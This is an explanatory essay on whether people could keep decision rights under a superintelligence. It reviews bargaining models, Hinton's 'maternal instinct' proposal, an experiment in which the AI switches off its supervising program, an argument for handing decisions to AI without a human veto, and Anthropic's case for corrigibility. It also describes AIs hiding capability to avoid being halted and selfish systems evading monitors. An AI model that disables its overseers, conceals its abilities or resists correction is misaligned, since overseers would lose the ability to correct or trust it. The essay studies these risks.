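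People can also gain leverage by threatening to do damage. Suppose the AI no longer needs them, but they could destroy 30 of its 100 units of output if bargaining failed. It would give up as much as 30% of its output to avoid this. If its output grew to 1,000 units and people could still destroy only 30, it would give up no more than 3%. A deal based only on threats isn't a mutualism either, since the AI would do better if people didn't exist.

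### How much the AI would have to care

Once the AI doesn't need people and they can't threaten it, they can be as well off as before only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents its degree of care by α, which runs from 0 to 1. The AI gives weight α to people's payoff and 1 − α to its own output. If κ is what it would produce with all the resources, giving people a share of 0.2 costs it 0.2κ and brings them a payoff of 0.63. It will be better off giving them that much only if

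$$0.63\,\alpha>0.2\,\kappa\,(1-\alpha)$$

The table shows how much care this requires. The middle column gives the least that could be enough under any way of bargaining. The last column gives the amount people would need if the AI had all the bargaining power.

| The AI's capability (κ) | Minimum care under any bargain | Care needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
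| 100 | 0.969 | 0.982 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

As capability grows, the care required approaches 1, the most an AI could have. The individual figures depend on the units used for the two payoffs, so 0.969 means little by itself, but the care required would rise towards 1 in any fixed units.

That rise depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. He assumes that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth more and more to the AI compared with what that unit is worth to people. This might be true of an AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible, but not of one that wanted to look after a single museum. Most of the alarming result comes from this premise. In simulations where the AI hardly needed people, had most of the bargaining power and could hurt them badly if bargaining failed, the median care required was 0.984 if the value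 of its goal grew with capability, but only 0.511 if it didn't.

Another result bears directly on domination and doesn't depend on the premise. Suppose people value both what they consume and being able to correct the AI. Correction interferes with the AI's goals, so it will accept correction only if it cares about people enough to tolerate the interference. In Mohseni's formula, if people give half their weight to control, the AI may need a degree of care of up to 0.29 if they would correct it 20% of the time, and up to 0.62 if they would correct it 80% of the time. So as people get better at overseeing an AI that they can't force to obey, it has to care about them more to allow the oversight.

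### Keeping an arrangement while power shifts

People might want to stop the development of AI before they lose their leverage. In another version of the model, they can halt development after a first period, or let it continue and bargain again later, when the AI will be stronger. Both sides might gain if development continued and the AI kept its promise to share the benefits. But people may halt development anyway, because they know the AI could break its promise once they were too weak to object.

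Making the AI care a little more about people doesn't always help. In one worked example, when the AI didn't care about people at all, they halted in 65% of the situations Mohseni tried even though both sides could have gained. That share rose to 86% when the AI's care was 0.8, because it was already giving people so much in the first period that they had more to lose. The wasteful halts disappeared only when its care rose just above 0.995.

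If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI would also have a reason to hide its ability, whether or not it cared about them. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

Care can also disappear through competition between AI systems. An AI that leaves resources for people has fewer to grow with than one that keeps everything. Suppose caring systems leave people a fifth of their resources, while monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 30% of what those have. Selfish systems then lose 15% on average, which still leaves them with more than caring ones, so they spread. If the monitors caught 80%, selfish systems would lose 24% on average and die out. But if the monitors were themselves AI systems from the same population, that 80% would fall as more of them became selfish. In this example, selfish systems would take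 over once they made up more than about 17% of the population.

Leverage over AI also may not protect everyone. If many groups of people can supply what the AI needs, they will compete until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the AI's supply of computing. This group needs no care from the AI until θ passes 0.92, while everyone else needs a degree of care of 0.81 at a θ of just 0.5. The gap comes from his assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more if bargaining failed, but both assumptions seem reasonable for people the AI could easily replace.

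### Objections to the model

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, for example, supply most complex cells with energy and descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Mohseni argues that such partnerships survive because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. But a microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do their essential work. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

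A more hopeful objection is that economic growth could make people very cheap to support, and Mohseni accepts that this would help. If human productivity grew as fast as the AI's capability, so that *s* and κ were always equal, the care required would stay at about 0.73 even if the AI had all the bargaining power. But people will always need some land, food and energy, and an AI that didn't care about them at all would have no reason to leave them even a small amount.

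Mohseni also accepts that an AI that didn't need people might leave them alone, and they would then keep what they had before. His claim that people would end up worse off requires the AI to want something they have, such as land or energy, which it could get by outbidding them without having to attack them. This requirement seems the weakest point in his argument, because how strongly an AI would compete for those resources depends on its goals, which the model assumes rather than explains.

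Other people expect institutions to protect them. If AI remained a tool, people would depend on the care of whoever controlled it. If AI systems were independent but subject to law, someone would have to enforce the law against them. Mohseni argues that once people had lost their leverage, enforcement would have to come from another AI, whose care for people would then matter, or from a limit built into the AI itself.

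He proved these results under stated assumptions, and the main exchange condition is simple enough to check by hand. But he assumed that greater capability would make AI more independent, stronger in bargaining and harder to hurt, and he did not measure how quickly this might happen. He discloses that he used the AI system Claude to help with the mathematics and writing, and says he reviewed the proofs himself. Other researchers have had little time to examine the preprint.

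### Which safeguards need leverage and which need care

Leverage and care can both secure good treatment, but they support different safeguards.

| Safeguard | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Trade | The stronger party needs something that it can't get more cheaply elsewhere. |
| Threats, including strikes and off switches | The weaker party can impose costs that are large compared with what the stronger one can produce. |
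| Contracts, legal rights and vetoes | Someone can enforce them against the stronger party, or it cares enough to honour them. |
| Bindings that the stronger party accepts in advance | The weaker party has enough leverage to obtain them, and they stay hard to undo after that leverage has gone. |
| Penalties for AI systems that stop caring | Independent monitors can catch enough of them and take away enough of their resources. |
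| Protected territory, consultation and rescue for a party with no leverage | The stronger party cares about the weaker one and goes on caring. |

People can be free of a superintelligence's domination only if they keep some real power over it, such as control of something it can't replace. Without that power, they might live very well under a superintelligence that cared about them perfectly, but Sparrow would be right that it was their master. Keeping that power becomes harder as the capability gap widens, because a more capable agent can find more substitutes and more ways around a threat.

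If people lost that power, how the AI treated them would depend mostly on whether it cared about them, and they would need to know beforehand whether it cared enough. Good behaviour is poor evidence of care while people still have leverage, since an AI that didn't care about them would also treat them well if it needed them. They would learn more by watching how it treated those who could neither help nor harm it, especially when it believed nobody was checking.

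## Proposals for sharing decisions with a superintelligence

Researchers and other writers have proposed several ways for people to live with a superintelligence. The proposals differ most in what people could still decide. A proposal under which people would be treated extremely well may still give them no decision rights.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that people could dominate machines much smarter than themselves. In a talk in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that any smart AI system would soon try to stay alive and gain more control (Rogelberg 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He wanted developers to give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would still protect people. He said a mother and her baby are "the only model we have" of a less intelligent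 being controlling a more intelligent one.

Hinton repeated the proposal in October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. According to ABC Color, he said that a baby's cry can determine what its mother does because her instinct drives her to respond. A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own code, so he wants developers to build one with a similar instinct that it would not want to remove. A mother may want to sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct her baby depends on. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* points out that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligence care about people in this way.

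Even if people had a cry like a baby's, it would give them very little power. A baby's cry changes what its mother does, but she interprets it and decides how to respond. When a baby screams during a vaccination, for example, a loving mother holds its arm still. Because she can refuse what the cry requests, the baby has no veto and no sphere of its own.

Other adults can also take a baby away from a mother who neglects it, but nobody, except perhaps another superintelligence, could rescue people from a superintelligence that neglected them.

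Hinton wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "an assistant is someone you can fire" (quoted in Boran, 2026, *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*). But the power to dismiss someone is a valuable decision right, and he is asking people to plan for life without it. He could answer that they will lose it anyway once machines are clever enough to resist. In that case, his proposal makes sense as a way to survive the loss of control, but it doesn't show how people could keep control.

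Babies grow up and start deciding for themselves, but in Hinton's model people never would. People also want incompatible things, and in his model the AI would settle quarrels between nations as a mother settles quarrels between her children.

### Objections about gender and dignity

Boran calls the proposal sexist, though not necessarily in intent. She objects that it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. She also thinks it distracts from the small, privileged group of people who build AI and from the need to hold them to account.

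Hinton could answer part of this objection by referring to parents instead of mothers, since his argument does not require the carer to be female. But Boran also doubts that maternal instinct is as simple or universal as the phrase suggests, and changing the word would not resolve that doubt. Parents differ greatly in how they respond to a baby, and some neglect or hurt theirs, so copying human care would not guarantee that an AI cared enough.

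She also reports an objection from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, so a computer could at best simulate caring. This would matter less if the simulation reliably produced the same behaviour, but as Boran says, it might stop doing so when the machine's incentives changed.

Fei-Fei Li, another AI researcher, prefers AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection to Hinton's AI mother would apply even if the mother were perfectly reliable. An adult could reasonably feel insulted as well as safe if someone else met her every need but nobody treated her as able to run her own life.

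### Care that builds the other's agency

Good care need not keep people dependent. In *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik (2023) argues that carers both meet another person's needs and help that person become able to choose and pursue her own goals. Brian Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, connects this kind of care with the formal models that AI researchers use for machines that help people.

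The father of the girl with arthritis, for example, could give her the weekly injection himself until she leaves home. Or he could teach her to do it, which would take longer and might hurt more at first, but would let her stay with friends without him. Both are caring, but only the second leaves her able to do more on her own.

Researchers have a measure that captures part of this idea. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. If a woman can reliably bring about any one of *n* different results, her empowerment is

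$$\log_2 n \text{ bits}$$

A person who can get to four places in her town has 2 bits of choice. If a helper shows her how to use the buses and she can then get to sixteen, she has 4 bits. The helper doesn't need to know where she wants to go, so this kind of help reduces the risk of guessing her wishes wrongly.

But the measure counts results regardless of whether they matter. Choosing among sixteen flavours of ice cream would also give her 4 bits. And a superintelligence could greatly increase what each person can do in private life while deciding everything that affects them all. Care for agency supports giving each person a generous sphere of their own, and it gives the AI a reason to avoid the enfeeblement that worried Russell. People would still need some other argument for a right to overrule the AI.

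### An experiment on care that lasts

Hinton assumes that an AI could keep caring as it continued to learn. In the November 2026 preprint *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh tested a small part of this assumption. Balogh reasoned that a machine has to be brought up to care before it can act as a mother, so in the experiment the AI is the child and another program is its mother.

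The AI operates in a tiny simulated world with two people, Anna and Béla, who sometimes become thirsty. It must bring a thirsty person clean water within two steps, which earns it 3 points, but it can also earn points by working on its own task. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the AI must replace it before serving anyone.

The AI learns a grade between 0 and 1 for every action. A grade of 1 means nobody has to come to harm, 0.2 means someone will go without water, and 0 means poisoning. The AI may choose only actions graded at least 0.5, or the highest-graded action if none reaches that level. Its own rewards influence its choice among the permitted actions, but they can't change the grades.

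The grades must account for what happens later. The table shows the AI's options when the water is poisoned and a thirsty person has two steps left.

| Action | Grade for its immediate effect | Grade after looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Give the poisoned water | 0 | 0 |
| Do its own task for one step | 1 | 0.2 |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 |

If the AI does its own task, it harms nobody at first but leaves itself too little time to replace the water and serve it. Replacing the water is the only acceptable action, and the AI discovered it without a demonstration.

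Balogh also shows why a penalty for doing harm would be a weaker safeguard than this veto. If the AI lost *c* points for neglecting someone, it would still neglect them whenever its own task was worth more than 3 + *c*. With a penalty of 100, it would neglect someone for a task worth 104.

In the main test, Balogh removed the mother after sixteen updates, when every grade was within 0.1 of the correct one. The AI then moved to a world with four people, and the reward for its own task rose from 2 to 60. In all five runs, it never permitted an action that the correct grades would have ruled out, and it caused only unavoidable harm. Balogh also reports 270 trials in which the AI had to speak to people, and it completed all of them without using a harmful word.

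A bad influence could still spoil the grades. Balogh let the AI learn partly from a second source that always reported that everything was fine. If this source has weight *f*, the grade for leaving someone thirsty moves towards

$$0.2(1-f)+f = 0.2+0.8f$$

This reaches the threshold of 0.5 when *f* is 0.375. At a weight of 0.35, the AI's choices stayed correct for all 1,500 updates. At 0.40, it began to permit neglect after 27 updates. The AI still had to learn that neglect was now rewarded, so wrong choices took more than a hundred further updates to exceed one in a thousand, and anyone watching only its behaviour would have noticed the problem late.

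The most worrying result came from a separate test where the AI could switch off its "mother", the supervisor. She stopped it whenever it tried to do harm, which lost it any later rewards. Balogh calculated that the AI would gain by switching her off unless the reward for helping people was at least 82% of the reward for its own task. When its own task was worth 6 points, it often switched her off in every one of the five runs. Balogh accepts that the safeguard doesn't protect the supervisor. An AI that reliably looks after the people it serves might therefore still remove whoever corrects it.

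The experiment doesn't show that care survives a widening capability gap. Balogh raised the AI's rewards and let it keep learning, but did not measure whether it became more capable than its mother. The guarantees also require the AI to predict the results of its actions correctly, and they cover only situations built from 27 combinations that Balogh specified in advance. Hinton is counting on an AI that could remove its own care choosing to keep it, but Balogh has no general result on whether it would.

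Anna and Béla can influence the AI only by being thirsty. They can't tell it that they would rather fetch their own water, or that its list of harms leaves something out. The experiment therefore puts them in the baby's position as well as giving the AI the mother's caring role.

### An audit of a superintelligence with limited powers

People would have much more power if a superintelligence governed under a constitution. Rost's political theory preprint *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) examines such an arrangement. The superintelligence would have one defined job, such as checking that countries keep a treaty, and human governments would decide everything else. They could suspend, replace or dissolve the arrangement, and it would end unless they regularly renewed it. Rost also assumes that the superintelligence at least tries to do its job.

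On paper, this lets people decide a large range of matters for themselves and gives them the final say on whether the arrangement continues. Rost asks whether these rights would still work when one side is far more capable. He sets out six requirements, applies each to a human institution, and then applies all six to the superintelligence.

| Requirement | Human institution | Problem with a superintelligence | What might solve it |
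|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | A Wisconsin court's use of software that predicts reoffending | People may be unable to follow its reasons even with full access to them | New theory |
| Accountability: it must explain itself and face sanctions | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its explanations, and it might evade sanctions | Technical progress |
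| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators, who held power for at most six months | It must accept limits that it could escape | Technical progress, though Rost considers this uncertain |
| Non-domination: people can contest and control its power | The European Commission | It can interfere at will because it is so capable | New theory |
| Subsidiarity: it acts only where lower levels of government can't | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Its success gives people reason to hand over more | Better institutions |
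| Resilience: government survives if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything may depend on one system | Better institutions |

Rost calls four of these failures structural, meaning that they would occur however people set up the arrangement. They are the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. He thinks better-designed institutions might overcome the last two, for example several AI systems that check one another or an independent court that enforces the limits on each system's job.

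There would be constant pressure to loosen those limits. Suppose the superintelligence checks treaties so well that parliaments ask it to manage disease outbreaks too, then water supplies. Each transfer of power might be sensible and democratic, but eventually little would be left for the parliaments to decide. An emergency could speed this up, because people would be reluctant to condemn a system for exceeding its powers if it had just saved them.

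A right to object might not stop the process either. National parliaments in the European Union can require the Commission to review a proposed law if enough of them think it interferes in matters they could handle themselves. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it, but gave lack of political support as the reason. It could have kept the proposal, because the parliaments could only force a review.

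Several safeguards on a superintelligence might fail together, as a comparison with central banks shows. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, politicians can still see whether prices are rising too fast, question its governor and eventually appoint a new one. But these checks all require someone outside the bank who can judge its performance. If nobody could judge a superintelligence's performance, publishing its reasoning and questioning it in parliament would be useless. People might keep the legal power to dismiss it without knowing when to use that power.

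Rost thinks legitimacy and non-domination require new theory. Many political philosophers hold that a government must justify its decisions with reasons that citizens can assess. If people can't follow a superintelligence's reasoning because they lack the tools to inspect it, engineers may eventually solve the problem. But if its reasoning requires thoughts that no human mind can have, inspection won't help, and philosophers would have to explain what justification could still mean. Pettit's remedy for domination is to give people control over whoever holds power, and Rost asks what such control could mean when the power holder outthinks them at everything.

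Someone might object that Rost made the result inevitable by judging a superhuman system by standards written for human governments. He replies that his requirements give mixed results for existing institutions, so they aren't rigged. This answers only part of the objection, because people run all those institutions, so the mixed results don't show that any superhuman system could pass. In a better reply, he accepts that the standards assume people and their rulers have comparable minds, but argues that finding out where this assumption matters is useful in itself.

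The audit covers a single superintelligence, and several with different aims might do better. It also doesn't rule out giving a superintelligence a narrower job. Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge it by results. For example, people can't follow every step by which a system predicts floods, but they can check whether the floods happened.

### The case for handing decisions over

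*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, June 2026) argues for deliberately giving AI most of the important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, was then a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and published the essay as a personal guest post.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI could become more virtuous than people, as well as more intelligent and much faster. Past societies kept slaves and tortured prisoners without seeing anything wrong with it, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to avoid comparable mistakes. AI systems that reflected carefully on ethics and changed their minds when they found better arguments might discover our mistakes and act on what they had learned.

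Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future guided by a fair compromise between moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future nobody guided towards any moral aim would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If both guesses are right, leaving people in charge would probably waste more than 99% of what could have been achieved. Most of the essay's urgency comes from these guesses.

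Bentham's Bulldog would hand over the decisions to AI only under several conditions. There should be strong evidence that the AI isn't secretly pursuing other aims. It should be good at philosophy and willing to revise its values, and its preferences should otherwise be consistent. It should first have proved itself in less important work, such as running a company. People should also spend a period making major decisions in consultation with AI before letting it decide alone.

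People would not keep a veto afterwards. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. In chess, however, both want to win. If Carlsen had staked the beginner's house on the game, the beginner could reasonably refuse to let him play, however good his moves were. A veto can protect what belongs to the less capable party even when it makes decisions worse on average.

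Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think consultation would be enough either, because people might hear good moral advice and ignore it. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong still eat it. The AI's most valuable decisions might therefore be the ones people would refuse to make. This is a serious argument for handing over power, but it also makes losing decision rights much more serious, because the AI would use its power to do things people had understood and rejected.

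### Whether the handoff would disenfranchise people

Among other answers to this charge, Bentham's Bulldog argues that most future minds may be digital. If these minds can feel and reason, keeping all power in human hands would disenfranchise far more beings than the handoff would. If each of them had ordinary political rights, AIs would eventually make nearly all the decisions because there would be so many of them.

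Another proposal is a compromise in which people keep the solar system, along with a large share of resources, and AI decides what to do with the rest of the universe. People would still control a vast domain, and few of them have plans that involve distant galaxies. But they could not enforce the compromise, so it would depend on the AI keeping to it.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that democratic participation may be valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions. Few people object to children being unable to vote, and adults already hand most political decisions to representatives. But children eventually gain the vote, and voters can remove their representatives. The essay proposes that an early handoff be reversible through some legal process. People would keep an important decision right if they could use that process in practice, but Rost's audit suggests the right might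 become useless as the capability gap grew.

Some readers replied that a company or government could control the digital minds and have them vote in its interests. Bentham's Bulldog answered that minds under such control wouldn't be the wise and virtuous ones the essay is about. That is true by definition, but people would still need a way to stop someone from seizing control after the handoff. In the essay, Bentham's Bulldog proposes an international project to build the AI, or a rule that systems from several companies must agree before they act. Agreement among the systems would be less reassuring if they had all learned the same mistakes.

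Another reader pointed out that most people already have almost no political power, yet can still run their own lives, and might be freer under a benevolent emperor than they are today. The reader also thought people in a republic where 99% of the voters were digital might hardly notice that it wasn't a dictatorship. Bentham's Bulldog replied that any one person's influence approaches zero in a large democracy. But millions of people who each have little influence can still remove a government together. Once digital voters vastly outnumbered humans, humans could lose every election even if they all voted the same way.

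It would also be hard to confirm that an AI was good enough at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers to judge it. But philosophers disagree about many of the most important questions, so they could recognise a clever argument without knowing whether its conclusion was true.

### Accepting correction even when confident

In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a constitution describing the character it wants its model Claude to have. Bentham's Bulldog approves of a passage in which Anthropic hopes that Claude will eventually follow the true ethics that binds every rational agent, if such an ethics exists. But Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down, even when Claude is confident that those efforts are mistaken.

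In the off-switch game, a machine defers to a person because it expects to learn something from her decision. Anthropic's main reason for deference is instead that training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values without realising it and be just as confident as a model with good ones. People can't yet inspect a model well enough to tell whether its values are good.

A made-up example shows how this reasoning works. Suppose developers train a hundred models, all equally certain that they should resist correction. Ninety have good values, and each would do 1 unit of good by resisting. The other ten would each do 100 units of harm. If all of them resist, the result is

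$$90\times 1 - 10\times 100 = -910$$

If all the models accept correction, people lose 90 units of good and avoid 1,000 units of harm. The models with good values are right about their own cases, but a rule that let every confident model resist would still do more harm than good. If developers could make bad values rare enough, say one model in a thousand, letting all thousand resist would preserve 999 units of good and cause 100 units of harm, which would favour letting them resist.

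Anthropic also wants people to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they have. Claude might know something that would justify disobeying them, but if they can't check it, they can't distinguish a model that disobeys for good reasons from one that only thinks its reasons are good. Anthropic admits that this policy will lead to a worse outcome if people stop Claude when it is right. It accepts this and asks Claude to accept it too.

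Under this arrangement, Claude may disagree openly and, much like a conscientious objector, refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. It should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape, and people keep the right to stop and change it.

Most people, however, don't hold that right. Anthropic has the final say over Claude's training and correction, and users can give Claude instructions only within limits Anthropic sets. The company bases its role on its current legal responsibility for Claude, not on a claim to special wisdom. For everyone else, the arrangement protects human control only as far as laws and public pressure can constrain Anthropic.

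Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more independence as trust grows. Like Bentham's Bulldog, it wants good evidence about an AI's values before the AI decides alone, though the essay is mainly about whether to hand over decisions, not when. The two differ more clearly about the period before people have that evidence. Until then, Anthropic wants a model to accept correction even when it is confident, while Bentham's Bulldog worries that steps to prevent a handoff might make it less likely ever to happen.

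A published ideal doesn't show how a model will behave. *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’* (Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney, 2026) cites Anthropic's constitution among its examples and warns that companies may talk about users' wellbeing and dignity while mainly serving themselves. It points out that caring for someone often means discouraging them from using a system, which conflicts with a company's interest in keeping its users.

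### Whether assistants leave decisions to their users

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 AI models behave when users try to hand over their decisions. The models included GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, both released in August 2025. One of the six sets of tests contained 500 messages in which an imaginary user asked the assistant to make an important life decision, such as whether to leave a job, and promised to act on the answer.

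An AI model wrote the messages. In early trials, assistants consistently left such decisions to the user, so Sturgeon and colleagues added reasons for the assistant to decide, such as the user being too stressed. A second model graded every reply, starting from ten and deducting points for each fault. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

| Developer | Leaving important decisions to the user | Respecting the user's unusual values |
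|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5 | 25.1 |
| Meta | 30.3 | 56.2 |
| All 25 models | 39.2 | 42.1 |

On important decisions, Google's models averaged 42.5%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. Models from the same company also differed greatly. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. A typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended what to do.

The last column comes from tests in which a user cared more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money. Sturgeon and colleagues checked whether the assistant helped her pursue it or steered her towards the money. Anthropic's models did best at leaving decisions to the user and worst at respecting her values, so an assistant can insist that a choice is hers while pressing her to choose what most people would want.

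In another set of tests, users asked for help working something out without being told the answer. Assistants scored 33.5% on average, and they typically explained every step and then gave the answer anyway. By Gopnik's standard, this is poor care, because the user gets a solution but may be no better at finding the next one.

A low score for leaving decisions to users is harder to interpret. Someone who asks an assistant to choose between two jobs has decided to delegate the choice, and refusing overrides that decision for her own good. She can also ignore the recommendation. An assistant that explained its advice and admitted what it didn't know about her might support her agency better than one that declined to answer.

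Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as targets. The tests used single messages in English from imaginary users, so they can't show what happens to people who rely on an assistant for years. Two of the AI graders agreed closely on whether replies left important decisions to the user, but 468 human graders, judging a sample of all the tests, often disagreed with one another about how well an assistant had supported someone's agency.

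Developers have released much more capable models since August 2025, so these scores may not describe current assistants. Sturgeon and colleagues found no sign that better models consistently support agency more. For example, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for refusing to act as a user's partner or close friend, but the Claude 4 models that replaced them scored between 12% and 24%.
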